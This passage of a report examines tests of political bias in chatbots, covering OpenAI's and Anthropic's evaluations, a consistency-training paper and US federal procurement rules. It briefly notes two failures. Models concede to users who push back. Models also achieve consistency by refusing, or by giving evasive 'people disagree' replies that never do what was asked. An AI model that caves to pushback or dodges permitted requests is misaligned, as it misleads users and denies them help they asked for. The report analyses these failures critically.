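| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9% | 24% | −15 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9% | 19% | −10 points |
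| Grok 4.3 | 27% | 16% | +11 points |

Only ChatGPT's gap was statistically significant. The percentages fit only one split of the list, with 67 questions about left-wing falsehoods and 33 about right-wing ones. With that split, all four models had similar overall accuracy, between 80 and 84 percent. Grok gave wrong answers to 11 of the 67 questions about left-wing falsehoods and 9 of the 33 about right-wing ones, so its tilt to the right appears only in its error rates.

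The test has three strengths. Just Facts fixed its analysis plan before asking any questions and used new accounts so that the chatbots could not adapt to a known user. It also published the questions, replies and evidence, which lets readers dispute specific answers and explain why.

The Just Facts test also has weaknesses that affect the signed errors. Just Facts avoided very easy and very hard questions, but those about left-wing falsehoods could still be harder than those about right-wing falsehoods. That could explain some of ChatGPT's signed error of −19, but it could hardly explain the 30-point gap between ChatGPT and Grok, which answered the same questions with almost the same accuracy. Each model answered each question only once, so we don't know how much its answers would vary between runs. Many of the questions were already online with their answers.

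The answer key depends on what each question measures. One question asked what share of households with children have a child who goes hungry because of poverty "on an average day". The answer is less than 1 percent, but counting families who struggled to afford food at some point in the year would give a far higher figure. Just Facts treats high estimates of child hunger as a left-wing falsehood, but a defender of those estimates could say they describe a different problem.

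Another question was whether the total death rate in the main trials of the Pfizer and Moderna COVID-19 vaccines was higher among people who took the vaccine or the placebo. The keyed answer is "about the same", because the difference was not statistically significant. Claude answered "vaccine", which Just Facts counted as a right-wing falsehood, although the vaccine group's death rate was 13 percent higher. Accepting Claude's answer would change its signed error from about −10 to −13 points.

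When Just Facts disputed a caveat that Claude had added to this answer, Claude conceded the point and thanked Just Facts for the correction. Agresti presents this as Claude admitting an error, but models often concede when users push back, so the concession is poor evidence of who was right.

A fairer answer key would need both sides' agreement. Each side could propose half of the questions and strike out any whose answer it can refute from published evidence. Just Facts has released its questions and the chatbots' replies, so its critics could already strike out the questions whose answers they can refute and recalculate the four signed errors.

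## Consistency as a developer's target

Developers also measure consistency, and some train their models to improve it. They usually aim for even treatment, so that a conservative's request gets the same quality of help as a progressive's. They test for this with mirrored prompts, which make the same request from opposite political sides, such as a request to argue for the Democrats' health policy and another to argue for the Republicans'.

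Treating political parties evenly is different from giving the same answers across versions. Suppose an old version writes three paragraphs for either party, and its successor writes three bullet points for either. Every answer has changed, but both versions treat the parties alike. A model that always writes three paragraphs for one party and one bullet point for the other gives stable answers but treats the parties unevenly.

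### OpenAI's evaluation

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses about 500 prompts on 100 topics. Each topic has five prompts, ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative, with a neutral one in the middle. GPT-5 Thinking, acting as the judge model, scored each reply from 0 to 1 (very biased) by looking for five kinds of bias:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint on political grounds
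- amplifying the slant of the prompt
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- favoring one side when several views are legitimate and the user has not asked for only one
- refusing a political question without a valid reason

OpenAI reports that GPT-5's bias scores were about 30 percent lower than those of earlier models. The worst scores it gives for those models are 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, so a 30 percent reduction is only 0.03 to 0.04 points on the scale. Even OpenAI's own reference answers did not score zero, so part of each score may be unavoidable, and the reduction in avoidable bias may be larger than 30 percent.

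Charged liberal prompts produced more bias than charged conservative ones. This could be a real asymmetry in the models, but the prompts do not match exactly, and one may be more provocative than the other. On the border, for example, the charged liberal prompt asks why "we" are funding "racist border militarization" while children die, and the conservative one asks why the military isn't being used against an invasion.

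OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real traffic and estimated that less than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most ChatGPT responses have nothing to do with politics. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that 5.75 percent of US conversations on Claude.ai touched on politics, public policy or social issues in one week. If ChatGPT's share were similar, OpenAI's limit would be about 0.17 percent of political responses, which is still low but 17 times the published figure. The share also varies over time. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that it was about 10 percent on Election Day. OpenAI's evaluation leaves out web search, which many people use for political news.

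### Anthropic's evaluation

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 mirrored pairs of prompts covering 150 topics and nine task types, including persuasive essays, jokes and research questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether the two replies in each pair were similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. It separately recorded refusals and whether replies acknowledged opposing views.

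Grok 4 scored 96 percent for even-handedness, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94 and GPT-5 scored 89, all between the extremes of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 mentioned earlier. Anthropic ran Claude, Grok and Llama with their vendors' system prompts but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without one. It acknowledges that system prompts can appreciably affect the results.

When GPT-5 judged a sample of the same replies, it agreed with Sonnet 4.5 on even-handedness 92 percent of the time. Because most pairs pass, the two judges would often agree by chance. If each passed 90 percent of the pairs, kappa, which corrects for this, would be only about 0.56.

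Newer Claude models score about the same or slightly higher. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes it as slightly more even-handed than Opus 5. Opus 5.5 scored slightly lower on election integrity, but within the margin of error. In October 2026, Anthropic reported an even-handedness score of 99 percent for Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026). The Stochastic Parrot, a machine-run news site, could not find the number of prompt pairs, the judge or the margin of error behind that score. In the site's own test, a judge from outside Anthropic passed two of the Claude models on 34 to 36 of 36 pairs. Even a perfect result on 36 pairs is compatible with a true pass rate of about 90 percent, so the test could not confirm a score of 99 percent.

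### Training a model to be consistent

Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, look for bias that appears only when replies are compared. GPT-5.5 wrote a sweeping critique of Christianity, but when given the same critical prompt about Islam, it declined to make a "blanket attack" and offered narrower criticism, though either reply might be defensible alone.

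Their test has 50 pairs of subjects, such as Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan or gun control and Second Amendment rights. For each pair, the researchers ask the model to describe both subjects as good, bad, right and wrong, using five prompt templates. This gives 1,000 pairs of replies, which GPT-5.5 scores in two ways:

- **Sentiment Consistency.** The judge reads both replies together and decides whether their rhetoric shows no bias, slight bias or frequent bias. Its guide lists 38 techniques, such as adding caveats to only one side's claims.
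- **Helpfulness Consistency.** The judge reads each reply separately and rates it unhelpful, partially helpful or helpful.

The second name is misleading, because the score averages helpfulness across the two sides instead of comparing them. If the three ratings count as 0, 50 and 100 percent, a model that fully helps the left and never helps the right scores 50, the same as one that partially helps everybody. The problem shrinks near the top of the scale. At 95 percent, the two sides' averages can differ by at most 10 points.

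The training works as follows.

1. The researchers took Wikipedia's list of controversial issues and had a language model select about 500 with a clear left-right divide.
2. They wrote 500 prompts of the form "Tell me how good [or bad] X is". During training, a judge rewarded helpful replies to these and penalized refusals and hedging.
3. They wrote another 500 prompts of the form "Tell me about X". For each one, Gemini 3.1 Pro produced a subtly left-leaning reply and a subtly right-leaning one to serve as anchors.
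4. The judge, also Gemini 3.1 Pro, placed each new reply to these prompts on a five-point scale between the anchors. The reward was highest at the midpoint, and the researchers multiplied it by a second reward for helpfulness.
5. They trained Qwen3-14B, a small open-weight model, on both sets together, adjusting it towards replies that earned higher rewards.

The multiplication in step 4 discourages empty balance:

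| Reply | Balance | Helpfulness | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substantive, at the midpoint | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Substantive, slightly slanted | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Noncommittal, at the midpoint | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Substantive, strongly slanted | 1 | 3 | 3 |

Sentiment Consistency rose from 20.9 to 61.5 percent and Helpfulness Consistency from 51.6 to 95.1 percent, which put the small model ahead of every leading model in the test. It also had the highest average score when each of three other judges did the scoring. The comparison is not quite fair, though, because the small model's training and the test both drew on the guide to the 38 techniques, and the other models had no such preparation.

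Tests that do not use this guide give better evidence. On Anthropic's mirrored prompts, the trained model's score rose from 82 to 98 percent, and its refusals fell from 4 percent to zero. Its choices between US policy proposals also moved towards the center in a test that three of the researchers had helped design for an earlier paper. Its score on that test went from −8.1 to −5.0, on an axis where a simulated Bernie Sanders scores −11.4 and a simulated Donald Trump scores +9.7.

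Phan and colleagues ran the same mirrored prompts on newer models from the vendors Anthropic had tested.

| Vendor | Anthropic's results, 2025 | Phan and colleagues' results, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 97% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 91% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| xAI | 96% (Grok 4) | 53% (Grok 4.3) |
| Anthropic | 95% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 90% (Claude Opus 4.7) |
| OpenAI | 89% (GPT-5) | 90% (GPT-5.5) |

Much of the 43-point drop between Grok versions may come from a difference in setup, such as the system prompt that Anthropic gave Grok 4. On Phan and colleagues' own 50 pairs, Grok 4 and Grok 4.3 had nearly the same average, 50.5 and 48.4 percent.

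### Scores across releases

Phan and colleagues also tested older models. The table shows a selection of releases, and the average is the mean of the two measures.

| Model | Average | Sentiment | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40.4% | 28.4% | 52.4% |
| o3 | 61.0% | 34.7% | 87.2% |
| GPT-5 | 64.7% | 42.6% | 86.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 52.1% | 31.9% | 72.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 43.0% | 35.4% | 50.8% |
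| GPT-5.5 | 57.2% | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 36.5% | 48.6% | 24.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 44.4% | 29.8% | 59.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.8% | 39.3% | 64.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.7% | 40.2% | 85.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.6% | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 67.5% | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| Grok 4.3 | 48.4% | 25.2% | 71.5% |

The scores do not rise steadily from one model to the next, and independent studies likewise found no steady direction in the political lean of OpenAI's models. GPT-5 scored higher than GPT-4o and o3, which agrees with OpenAI's own result, but GPT-5.2 lost nearly all of GPT-5's gain over GPT-4o. Lower helpfulness accounts for 18 of the roughly 22 points lost between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, so the decline came mainly from the model answering less readily, not from greater slant.

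The ranking of vendors also depends on the test. Claude Opus 4.1 beat GPT-5 by 6 points in Anthropic's evaluation but trails it by 20 here. Scores also vary with phrasing. Grok 4.1 Fast's Sentiment Consistency was 18 percent when the prompt began "Tell me how" and 71 percent when it began "Argue that", so a different mix of templates could reorder much of the table.

### What the US government requires

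President Trump's July 2025 executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" also made neutrality a condition for selling language models to federal agencies. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) quotes the order's two principles. Under "truth-seeking", models must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", they must not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), and developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

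The last rule concerns a developer's intent, but mirrored prompts measure only a model's behavior. A model could fail a mirrored test because of its training data even if nobody meant it to favor a side.

In practice, compliance has mostly meant documentation. In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, Vought (2025) told agencies to obtain from vendors an acceptable use policy, a summary document such as a model card, resources for users, and a way to report outputs that violate the principles. Agencies may also ask for bias evaluations, such as tests with political prompt pairs, but the memo sets no passing score. A vendor that refuses to correct a violation can lose its contract. The law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* that the guidance does not prohibit any particular model.

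Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing policies, and the memo expires after two years unless the government extends it. The Pentagon issued contract templates in October and told its buyers that compliance is mandatory.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, had softened its own wording a few weeks earlier. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that the GSA's new clause no longer bans embedding partisan judgments and instead requires vendors to use "reasonable efforts" to make models answer factual questions accurately. The government can run automated tests for bias and truthfulness, and vendors must report within seven days any change that materially increases bias. The law firm Baker Botts had criticized an earlier draft for giving no standard for "ideological content" and relying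 on undisclosed benchmarks.

The seven-day rule could reveal some unannounced changes, at least to the government. But a vendor can comply reliably only if it tests the model before and after each change and knows how much the scores vary when the model hasn't changed.

### High scores without good answers

Treating both sides evenly is a poor target when the evidence favors one of them. For example, one user might ask a model for research showing that humans caused most of the warming since 1950, and another might ask for research showing that they did not.

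| Model's behavior | Treats both requests alike? | Gives an accurate picture? |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses both | Yes | No, gives no information |
| Tells both users that experts are divided | Yes | No |
| Makes an equally strong case for each | Yes | No |
| Answers the first and corrects the second | No | Yes |

A judge that only compared the replies would fail the accurate model and pass the other three.

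A model can be consistent by refusing to answer either side, and this is the problem developers guard against best. OpenAI counts unjustified refusals as bias, Anthropic reports them separately, and Phan and colleagues measure helpfulness. These safeguards are necessary because a model can be consistent but unhelpful. Of the commercial models Phan and colleagues tested, Claude 3 Opus has the highest Sentiment Consistency and the lowest helpfulness.

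Evasive answers are harder to catch. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a check on 250 prompts in which GPT-5, as the judge, sometimes passed pairs where one reply sounded neutral but never did what the user asked. Such a reply might say only that the issue is complex and that people disagree. Claude marked these pairs as uneven. OpenAI's evaluation also uses GPT-5 as its judge, though with different instructions, so it may miss some of these evasions too.

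When Phan and colleagues added Anthropic's public system prompt on even-handedness to Claude Opus 4.7, Sentiment Consistency rose from 39.3 to 50.8 percent, but helpfulness fell from 64.3 to 52.4 percent, so the average of the two barely changed. Measuring both revealed this trade-off, which their training avoided by raising both scores.

Neither score shows whether a caveat is warranted. In its measure of opposing perspectives, Anthropic gives credit for qualifications such as "however", even where the evidence is settled. It also instructs Claude to be factually accurate and to present several perspectives where empirical or moral consensus is lacking. OpenAI likewise penalizes one-sided coverage only where several views are legitimate. These rules are sensible, but the published scores do not show how often models apply them correctly to settled facts.

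A consistency target can treat unequal claims as equal. Phan and colleagues list false balance among their 38 techniques, yet their training gives the highest reward to the midpoint between a left-leaning and a right-leaning reply. If the accurate answer is slightly to one side, it earns 6 instead of 12. Their test has a similar problem. It pairs veganism with the carnivore diet, and one template asks for evidence that each is good. If the nutritional evidence is stronger for one diet, accurate replies should differ.

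Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the midpoint on an issue is not necessarily the consensus position. They say their training leaves consensus positions intact, but they report no test of factual accuracy. Fulay and colleagues found that training for truth can produce a left lean, and Phan and colleagues cite this finding as a reason to correct models afterwards. If any of that lean came from more accurate answers, the correction could make the model less accurate.

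Researchers could test for this trade-off by asking Qwen3-14B about a list of settled facts, half of them awkward for each political side, before and after the training. If the trained model stated fewer of those facts plainly, the training would have achieved some of its gain in consistency by making the model less accurate.
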